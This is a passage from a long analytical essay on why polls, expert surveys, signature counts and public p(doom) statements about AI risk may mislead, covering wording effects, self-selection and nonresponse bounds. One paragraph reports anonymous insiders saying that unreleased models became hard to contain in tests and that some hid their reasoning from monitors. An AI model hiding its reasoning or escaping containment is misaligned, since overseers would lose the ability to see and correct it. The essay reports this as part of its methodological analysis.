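Selection among the experts could have produced some of these gaps. After few people answered a trial run, Pew rewrote its invitation to stress the importance of the topic and added a $25 gift card, whereas ESPAI's organisers had deliberately kept their topic vague. The experts would match the public's 35% on major harm if those who didn't expect it had been about 2.2 times as likely to respond as those who did. That ratio is large, but the Facebook vaccination survey had one of the same size. The gap in optimism is much harder to explain this way. For only 17% of experts to expect a positive effect on the country, the optimists would have to have been more than six times as likely to respond as the others. The surplus of men doesn't explain the gap either, because although 63% of male experts were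 optimistic, compared with 36% of female experts, an equal mix would still have given about 50%.

"Major harm to humans" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so the public's 35% isn't an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave a smaller AI disaster by 2050 a much higher probability than its public sample did, so the public isn't always the more pessimistic group.

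### Worry, regulation and probability

Polls find people with almost every combination of worry about AI, support for regulating it and belief that it will cause human extinction, though newspapers often treat the three as one sentiment.

The experts in Pew's survey were less than a third as likely as the public to be more concerned than excited about AI, yet nearly as likely to fear that the government would regulate it too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a random panel, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. Only 84 respondents were that optimistic, so the 43% figure could be off by about 14 points, but clearly many people who expect AI to do good still want more regulation.

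A high stated probability doesn't imply worry either. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, half of adults put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 15% or more, but 68% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. At most 32% worried more than that, so at least 18% of adults gave extinction a chance of about 15% or more and hardly worried about AI. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters called extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% called it likely and did rank AI that high. Voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to prioritize AI.

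Support for regulating AI can also be far more common than fear of AI or belief that it will cause extinction. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, 28% worried about AI at least a fair amount, and 4% thought it the most likely cause of human extinction. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), an April survey of 1,099 adult citizens, 75% wanted more regulation, 47% described themselves as concerned and 23% as scared. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll want the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Someone could want that even if they think losing control is improbable, because they think it would be terrible.

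### Accurate polls of unsettled opinions

A good random sample can show, to within a few points, what American adults would say if a pollster asked all of them the same question. AP-NORC and Pew used separate panels, seven months apart, and their results differed by one point on whether AI is moving too fast. But removing selection bias doesn't make the respondents better informed. A survey of every adult would measure the public's estimate of extinction risk exactly, and that estimate could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

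Many of the people answering also know little about the subject. In early 2026, 22% of the adults in the Annenberg survey had heard only a little or nothing about AI. In Pew's survey, 16% of respondents chose "not sure" when asked about the pace of AI development. People who say they know more aren't necessarily a better guide. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Some of that gap may come from careless respondents who pick the strongest answer each time, and so claim both great knowledge and great concern.

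Some answers suggest that people hadn't thought much about the future of AI before being asked. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 47% said that AI was already better than professionals at translating languages, and 45% said that it would be in ten years. The drop is within sampling error, but the second figure would have been higher if people had expected the technology to improve. Opinions also change quickly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of growing more positive.

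Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot, and that responses could depend heavily on the wording and the answer options. It expected the June 2023 questionnaire to take about four minutes. At the Harvard talk, people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 points in about an hour. A random sample would show more exactly how many Americans choose 15% in a four-minute survey, but not how many would still give that answer after an hour's discussion.

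## How much of the answer comes from the wording of the question?

Survey organisers can measure how much wording affects answers by randomly giving each respondent one of two versions of a question. The two groups of respondents then differ only by chance. If worried people were more likely to respond, they will be overrepresented about equally in both groups, so the difference between the groups' answers still shows the effect of the wording. Suppose everyone invited would have answered 5% on average to one version and 9% to the other, and selection adds three percentage points to both. The respondents will average 8% and 12%, which is still a difference of four points.

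People who ignored the survey might react to wording more strongly than those who answered it. If answers differ between versions of the question, wording affects them, but the difference doesn't show which version gets closer to what people believe, let alone to the truth.

### Dates that move with the question

Grace and colleagues used this method for several topics in ESPAI. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60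 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, and the two versions differed by more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task". Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they would have to expect a great deal of disruption for this difference to add 69 years. Respondents were assigned to the sets of questions at random, so something in the sets caused the gap, but we can't tell from the survey which part.

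The answers also depended on whether people were asked for dates or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years would pass before an event became that likely. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of the event happening within each. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it partly reflects the organisers' decision to give each format to half the sample.

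Changes over time are less sensitive to wording. The combined forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year gap between the two question formats. But the organisers used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was nearer than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

### Three questions about extinction

Wording had less effect on the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment. The only odd median is the 10% for human inability to control AI, which is twice the figure for AI advances in general. That looks incoherent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined.

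The median doubled because of a small difference in the answers. Of the people asked about control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. Most people choose round numbers, so the median drops from 10% to 5% when the share answering 10% or higher falls from just above half to just below it. With groups of 661 and 1,321 people, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten. The 100-year limit lowered the share from 47% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to chance and is at least the direction you would expect from a time limit.

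Wording seems to have affected the mean answer but not the median, which was 5% for both questions. Researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes from very good to very bad, but the mean was 16.2% when the question was only about extinction or disempowerment. The first figure should logically be higher, because that question was conditional on machines surpassing people at every task, and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents who had to set aside some probability for good and neutral futures perhaps had less left for the worst.

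### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their medians fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. The Institute then asked the same people again, but showed them ten examples of known probabilities and had them fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president.

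| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Selection can't explain the drop, because the sample was the same. But the Institute didn't assign the two methods at random. People gave percentages first and odds later, and the examples were introduced with the odds format, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the order, the format or the examples.

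Further work suggests that the examples strongly influenced the answers. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the Institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the rarest one left. They may not have known how to judge such small probabilities, or they may have chosen the bottom of the list to show that they thought the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the organisers ended the list.

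Neither the odds nor the percentages reliably show the public's real opinion. If the chance of extinction from any cause were 1 in 15 million between 2022 and 2100, and stayed the same for every later period of that length, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, several times as long as mammals have existed. Few people can have meant that, but percentages can mislead just as badly. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%.

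Earlier experiments found similar effects for more ordinary dangers. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) had people estimate unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates. Showing people other risks for comparison didn't reduce that effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Each of the Institute's two changes can therefore affect estimates on its own, although these experiments don't suggest that either would make an estimate 600,000 times smaller.

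One possible reason is that a small risk feels larger as odds. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the same number as about 30 points riskier when it was written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. Someone who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely might be content with 1%, but find 1 in 100 alarming and write a much larger X. But the difference between formats may shrink for risks of 0.1% or less, so it probably explains only the first part of a fall to 1 in 30 million. The effect of format also varies. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who gave avalanche estimates as frequencies had lower averages than people who gave percentages, but only in some cases.

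Examples can also make people more accurate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Her estimate rose, so examples don't always push answers down. But she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, and nobody has similar knowledge of how extinction by AI compares with either.

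The Institute has tried to find out which ways of asking work by testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who led this experiment, had answers from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up in a larger sample, and the Institute doesn't seem to have published results from one since. No one seems to have repeated the comparison of percentages and odds for extinction either.

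### Could the same effect explain the researchers' 5%?

If researchers answer the way the college graduates did, ESPAI's 5% could reflect belief in a far smaller probability. Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5. That makes sense if people start with a number and round it, but they may start with a feeling, such as "improbable, but I can't rule it out", and then pick a number to match. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million, so a group can give a median of 5% without firmly believing that the probability is close to that.

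Her point that the many answers of 10% or more can't all stand for tiny chances is stronger, but it supports the survey's mean better than its median. About 20% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% but less than 10%. If they all meant practically zero, the median would fall below 5%, but the mean would drop only from 9% to about 8%, and 38% of researchers would still have given at least 10%.

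Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought hard about AI would already have come across such examples and would give lower estimates than their colleagues. Their estimates were similar or higher. This is weak evidence, because worried people have more reason to think about AI, which could hide any lowering effect. It is also possible to read about AI for years without comparing its dangers with rare events such as being struck by lightning.

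She is also right that the drop to 1 in 30 million is a single surprising result, and that answers given as odds aren't necessarily more reliable. Persoskie and Downs's work makes it less surprising that such an effect exists, but its size is still surprising.

Experts and superforecasters may well be less affected by the wording. Most of the XPT's experts had thought about their estimates before the tournament, and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that the superforecasting programme used questions that resolved quickly, because it was meant to help intelligence analysts. Practice on such questions doesn't necessarily teach anyone to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one among the college graduates would turn the AI experts' 3% into 1 in 20,000. The Institute hadn't tried the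 odds format on either group by September 2024. AI Impacts already assigns versions of its extinction question at random, so it could test the effect on researchers by having half of them answer in odds.

Careless or rounded answers cause a separate problem, because errors near zero can hardly cancel out. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million can overstate it by almost 100 percentage points but understate it by at most a ten-thousandth of a point. If 1,000 people all believed one in a million and 20 of them entered 50% by mistake, the group's mean would be 1%, or 10,000 times what any of them believed, though the median wouldn't change.

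A scale of whole percentages also makes small risks hard to report. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* told people that certain drugs had side effects in 0.1% or 0.01% of cases and asked how likely they were to get them. The scale offered 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, so nobody could repeat the figure they had read, and anyone who didn't choose 0% had to overstate the 0.01% risk at least a hundredfold. Overall, participants rated their own risk higher than the figures they had been given. Rounding on such a scale could turn a tiny chance into 1%, but rounding alone couldn't turn it into 5%.

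### When a forecast of votes became a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who write up a survey. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and published the finding that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid one. The blogger titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, showed that nobody had asked the experts for that chance. Three different questions had become mixed up:

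- The main text reported the probability that progress will be rapid.
- A footnote described the probability that LEAP's panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030.
- The questionnaire asked what percentage of the panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030.

Even for someone who reasons perfectly, the chance of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The Institute scores forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average share they expect, in this case 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, that would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. If the expert still expected 85% to choose "rapid" correctly but nobody to choose it wrongly, the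 same answer would imply about a 27% chance. The published figure could therefore have been too high or too low as an estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the results. Both now give 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description, but we still don't know how respondents understood the question. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. If most respondents thought they were giving the chance of rapid progress, the original sentence was accidentally close to what they meant.

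The same doubt applies to any calculation that treats these shares as probabilities. This includes the rough estimate of a 4% to 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which used the shares as weights. Without the weights, the panel's forecasts show only that the overall figure should lie between 2% and 10%.

Karger defended the indirect question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Nobody could then score a forecast of the progress itself, but anyone could count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that asking about the panel yields something useful from an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. titotal agreed that the Institute should be able to score some questions, but replied that a single number can't separate what someone expects of AI from what they expect of the panel. An expert who thinks the panel will split evenly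 may see an even chance of rapid progress, or may think that the panellists will answer at random. titotal suggested asking for the chance of each scenario directly and adding a question about the votes. That would make the survey slightly longer, but it would provide both the expert's opinion and a way to check the forecaster. titotal acknowledged that the error affected only one of the 18 questions, and Karger pointed out that several pieces of evidence support each of the white paper's five main findings.

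The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. An expert who expected less than that had no lower scenario to choose, and one who was unsure might have taken the slowest option as the least progress it was reasonable to expect. The college graduates seem to have used their list of rare events in a similar way. The Institute could measure the effect on LEAP's experts by offering a random half of them a fourth scenario with less progress.

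## Are the people who speak publicly about AI risk typical of the field?

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, but most of the estimates in the news come from people who volunteered them. Before an opinion becomes widely known, someone has to decide to voice it, and their employer has to let them, unless they resign or speak anonymously. Then a journalist has to quote them, and readers and other journalists have to remember what they said.

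### How a moderate field can look polarised

Researchers with strong opinions about AI risk are probably more likely to speak publicly and to get press coverage. A researcher who puts the risk at 80% has an urgent reason to speak, and one who thinks the idea is nonsense may want to calm people down. A researcher who puts it at 5% has less reason to speak, and that estimate makes a less interesting headline.

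Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 900 put the risk at 5%, 50 at zero and 50 at 80%, and that those at either extreme are ten times more likely to speak publicly than the other 900.

| Estimate | Researchers | Chance of speaking publicly | Public voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 (5%) | 20% | 10 (26%) |
| 5% | 900 (90%) | 2% | 18 (47%) |
| 80% | 50 (5%) | 20% | 10 (26%) |

In the example, the moderates make up 90% of the field but less than half of those who speak publicly. The mean estimate is 8.5% among all the researchers and 23% among those who speak publicly, although the median is 5% in both groups. The field looks polarised even though nobody has exaggerated.

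A tenfold difference is plausible because the ratios at successive stages multiply. If people with extreme views were only 1.8 times as likely as moderates to get through each of the four stages, they would be about ten times as likely to get through all of them.

### Who speaks and whom journalists quote

Employers' influence is easiest to see when people leave. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn of AI's dangers. Jacob Coxon posted his warning as he left Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found his departure especially striking because the company has made responsible development part of its identity.

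Some people speak publicly about AI risk while still working at AI companies. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate while employed at Anthropic. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager there, wrote, in support of a petition, that the pace of AI pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Anthropic evidently tolerates some public alarm from its staff, but outsiders can't tell how many worried employees keep quiet to protect their jobs, or how many unworried ones do so to avoid arguing with their colleagues.

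Journalists then choose from the people who are willing to talk. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, cite a 2019 study of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space given to experts. Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured experts from industry, who have a commercial interest in AI, over academics. A few reporters also have a lot of influence over who gets heard. Ryazanov and colleagues cite another study in which one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI.

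Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. The coverage also focused more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. Researchers who had been worried for years may have become much more visible in those months even if their number didn't grow.

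Opinion pages select people differently, because the writers usually choose the subject. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces mainly about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31, company staff 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10, while academics and company staff wrote the other four together. From 2022 the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, while much of the international coverage was about extinction. But Swedish media sometimes use Max Tegmark, a physicist who puts p(doom) above 90%, as their expert on AI. Someone who followed the debate through his interviews would get a different impression of Swedish academics from someone who read their articles.

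### Lists of p(doom) values

In late 2026, a public list of p(doom) values had entries for 39 people. Two, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had said only that the probability is more than zero. The other 37 values have a median of 20% and a mean of 36%, using the midpoint of any range and the stated limit where someone said "more than" or "less than". Ten of the 37 people gave 70% or more, and four gave less than 1%.

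About three-quarters of the 37 people on the list gave at least 10%, compared with between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents, depending on the question. If the list were a sample of the same researchers, those who gave at least 10% would have been three to five times as likely to appear on it as those who gave less. Paul Christiano thought a difference that large was implausible for ESPAI, but nobody tried to make the list representative.

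The list of public estimates includes two technology journalists, a live streamer, two philosophers, a statistician and the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, so it isn't a sample of AI researchers. It covers only well-known people who have stated a probability in public, which leaves out researchers who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, don't trust such numbers.

The entries also differ in age and meaning. The list gives 2025 as the date of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's estimate of 5% to 50%, but it comes from a 2011 interview. Hinton gives 10% to 20% when he takes other people's opinions into account and more than 50% when he goes by his own impression. A journalist can accurately quote either figure, and the choice determines whether Hinton sounds fairly close to the ESPAI mean or far above it.

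### Why a count of signatures has no denominator

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show that some serious researchers are worried, but not how common that worry is in the field.

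To turn a number of signatures into a share, you need to know how many people had the chance to sign. Suppose 2,000 professors of AI heard about the statement. It would have 100 professors' signatures if 5% of them agreed with it and all of those signed, or if 80% agreed and one in 16 of those signed. Nobody recorded how many people read the statement and disagreed, or agreed but didn't sign.

Counting signatures can understate support as easily as overstate it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that 59% of the American adults in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll supported that year's open letters on AI. If that share holds for the whole country, the letters had about 150 million American supporters, several thousand times the number of people who signed. The poll used an opt-in sample, so the true share may be some way from 59%, but unlike a signature count, the poll does estimate what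 share of people support the letters.

A signature is also weak evidence of how large someone thinks the risk is. David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 statement, wanted a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. Its signatories include the podcaster Lex Fridman, who has put p(doom) at 10%, and Tegmark, who has put it at more than 90%. Someone who put it at 1% could have signed just as consistently, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 80 million deaths.

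In a longer letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes a survey of the letter's earliest signatories, who included experts whom the Institute had personally asked to sign. Even they didn't all agree with every line, and they signed because of many different risks. The survey can help explain why people signed, but it can't show how signatories differ from the rest of the field, because it left out everyone who refused to sign.

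In October 2025 the same Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The number of signatures doesn't measure how much concern had grown since 2023, because the Center for AI Safety had sought signatures from experts and other notable people, whereas anyone could sign the call for a ban. The heads of the leading AI companies had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a priority, but they were not among the signatories when the call for a ban appeared.

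### Company leaders, their employees and everyone else

The heads of AI companies are among the most quoted people in the debate, and they expect faster progress than most experts do. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Later that year, LEAP experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Amodei also said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, while the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

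The leaders could be right even though they are unusual. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

The leaders' forecasts don't seem typical of the wider industry either, since LEAP's industry experts gave forecasts similar to those of its other experts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and forecasts varied much more within groups than between them.

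The views of a leading company's staff may be closer to those of their chief executive. In August 2026 Anthropic put similar questions to its own employees and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

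The two samples also differed in how they were recruited and which answers they could give. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll, and Anthropic didn't weight their answers. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in panel and, unlike the staff, could choose "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of adults did so, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Including those responses would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Public opinion was also changing quickly, as the figure was 44% in a new sample of adults in September.

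Nonresponse can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. If only 39% of all Anthropic staff expected a Nobel-level discovery, they would have to have been about 16 times as likely to answer as the rest of the staff. More likely, people who expect fast progress choose to work at Anthropic, and working there strengthens that expectation. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of American adults said it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters.

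The survey covered what AI will be able to do, not how dangerous it will be, so the 91% doesn't directly measure fear of an AI catastrophe. According to Park, Anthropic also put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied growth of 17.1% in 2030 for the median employee and 5.4% for the median adult. When Karger and colleagues asked company employees for a growth forecast, the median was about 2.5%. Those were different people, surveyed earlier, but much of the gap may come from the model rather than from what Anthropic's employees would have predicted if asked.

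Evidence about employees' fears comes mostly from the press. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models are safe to sell. Mills relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' debates. They said the models had become hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

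The sources were anonymous, so they could say things that might get a named employee fired. But Mills doesn't say how many employees agree with them, and "many" could mean 5% or 80%. Two dozen people would be less than 2% of the number of Anthropic employees who answered the August survey, and a worried employee has more reason to talk to a reporter than one who thinks the models are fine. So the sources are more reliable on what happened in the tests than on what their colleagues believe. Fortune (2026) quotes one insider's claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Either company could check this with a confidential poll of its staff.

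### Testing for hype and motivated dismissal

Some critics think warnings about AI are marketing, and others think people dismiss the danger to protect their businesses. Both claims may be true of different people. They imply opposite differences between what people say in public and in private, and opposite effects of having money at stake.

| Comparison | If warnings are marketing | If dismissals protect business |
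|---|---|---|
| Public and anonymous answers | speakers are less worried in private | speakers are more worried in private |
| People with and without a stake | those with a stake give higher estimates | those with a stake give lower estimates |
| Words and costly actions | companies warn of danger but give up nothing to reduce it | people who deny the danger quietly take precautions against it |

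Employees don't seem less worried in private than in public. Mills's sources expressed more alarm than their companies' official statements did, and several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Leaking that a company can't safely sell its best product seems unlikely to help promote it, although some investors may be impressed to hear that its models are too powerful to release. Anthropic's internal poll also suggests that Amodei's public forecasts of rapid progress aren't just publicity, because most of the staff who answered expect something similar. The poll is weaker evidence, since the company ran it and published the results, and many employees probably gain if investors believe that AI will advance quickly.

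None of this tests whether executives, the people critics usually accuse of marketing, say what they believe. That would require comparing their public statements with their own anonymous answers, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The same is true of investors and executives who dismiss the risk. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has put p(doom) at zero, and there is no anonymous answer from him to compare with that.

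ESPAI found the same median estimate for extinction or disempowerment among researchers in industry and in academia. If commercial interests strongly distorted estimates in one direction, the two groups should differ. Karger and colleagues also found little difference between company employees and other groups, though only on economic questions. Similar medians could still hide distortion if some people in industry exaggerate the risk and about as many play it down. Academics may have a stake too, since warnings and promises can both attract research funding.

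Among public figures, people who have left AI companies tend to give higher estimates than those who run them. Amodei puts p(doom) at 10% to 25%, and Benjamin Mann, another co-founder of Anthropic, at no more than 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, puts it at 70% to 80%, and David Duvenaud, formerly of Anthropic, at 85%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. You would expect the opposite pattern if the companies' leaders were inflating the risk to sell their products. The pattern would fit with leaders playing the risk down, but also with everyone being sincere, because worried people are more likely to leave.

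Warnings are easy to give, so they are more convincing when the speaker gives something up. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's leading AI companies. The companies' own record is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies went on to release bigger models and file to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of possible cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said that its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out.

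Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first restrict its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These delays probably cost money, which counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. But the delays may also have commercial benefits, because a harmful release could lead to lawsuits or scare off investors just before a share sale.

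A company's warnings may be sincere even if it keeps building AI. Fortune's insider said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Someone who believes a rival would otherwise build the same system less carefully might act just like someone who doesn't believe in the danger at all.

Support for regulation is just as hard to interpret. *Measuring the Machine* reports that critics accused prominent signatories of the 2023 letters of trying to shut out competitors, while others observed that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused the work themselves. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. That would slow Anthropic down, but it might burden a smaller rival more, because the rival would have fewer lawyers and safety researchers. A company's support for a rule would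 be more informative if the rule burdened that company more than its competitors.

Sceptics' precautions could show that they are insincere, as when an executive calls extinction by AI absurd while paying staff to prepare for it. Opposing regulation doesn't show this, because someone who honestly thinks the risk is zero would also oppose costly rules. A sceptic's views after a change of job might be informative if the move removed their stake in AI, but Yann LeCun has worked for AI companies throughout the debate, first Meta and now his own. No one seems to have found that LeCun or Andreessen privately holds a different view or prepares for a risk he dismisses, so the charge that they dismiss the risk for money rests only on their having a motive.

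## How can self-selection be corrected?

To correct a survey for self-selection, an analyst has to make assumptions about the people who didn't answer. The weaker those assumptions are, the wider the range of possible results.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The true share of concerned researchers combines the share among those who answered with the share among those who didn't. If r is the response rate,

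true share = r × share among respondents + (1 − r) × share among non-respondents

A survey measures the response rate and the share of respondents who hold a view, but not the share among non-respondents, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. In ESPAI, 15% of researchers responded, and 38% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among all invited researchers is therefore between 5.7% (0.15 × 38%) and 90.7% (5.7% plus the 85% who didn't respond). Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate such bounds without untestable assumptions about the missing answers. The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't respond, so inviting more researchers wouldn't narrow it.

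The same reasoning puts the mean estimate, which was 9% among respondents, between 1.4% and 86.4%. It puts no limits on the median, which would be zero if the missing 85% all thought there was no risk and 100% if they all thought disaster was certain. This method works for a median only if more than half of those surveyed respond. AI Impacts could use it to account for people who left its survey partway, because they were only 5% of those who started. Manski (2016) calculated such an interval for median household income, using a US government survey that most people answer.

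In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from non-response. They show that a pollster who knows nothing about the non-respondents can minimize the largest possible error by reporting the midpoint of the bounds. The total margin of error is then about half the non-response rate. For ESPAI, that gives 48%, plus or minus 42.5 points. In a New York Times/Siena poll of July 2024, 1,532 of more than 113,000 voters responded. The published margin was 2.8 points, while the formula gives 49.

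The midpoint is ten points above the survey's 38% only because it treats half of the missing researchers as concerned, so it isn't a better estimate of what researchers think. The worst case is also a poor guide to the likely error, since election polls usually miss by a few points, not 49. But pollsters know how large their errors tend to be because they can compare their polls with election results, and there is no similar check on surveys of researchers' opinions of AI.

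Bounds become more useful when there is reason to limit what the non-respondents might think:

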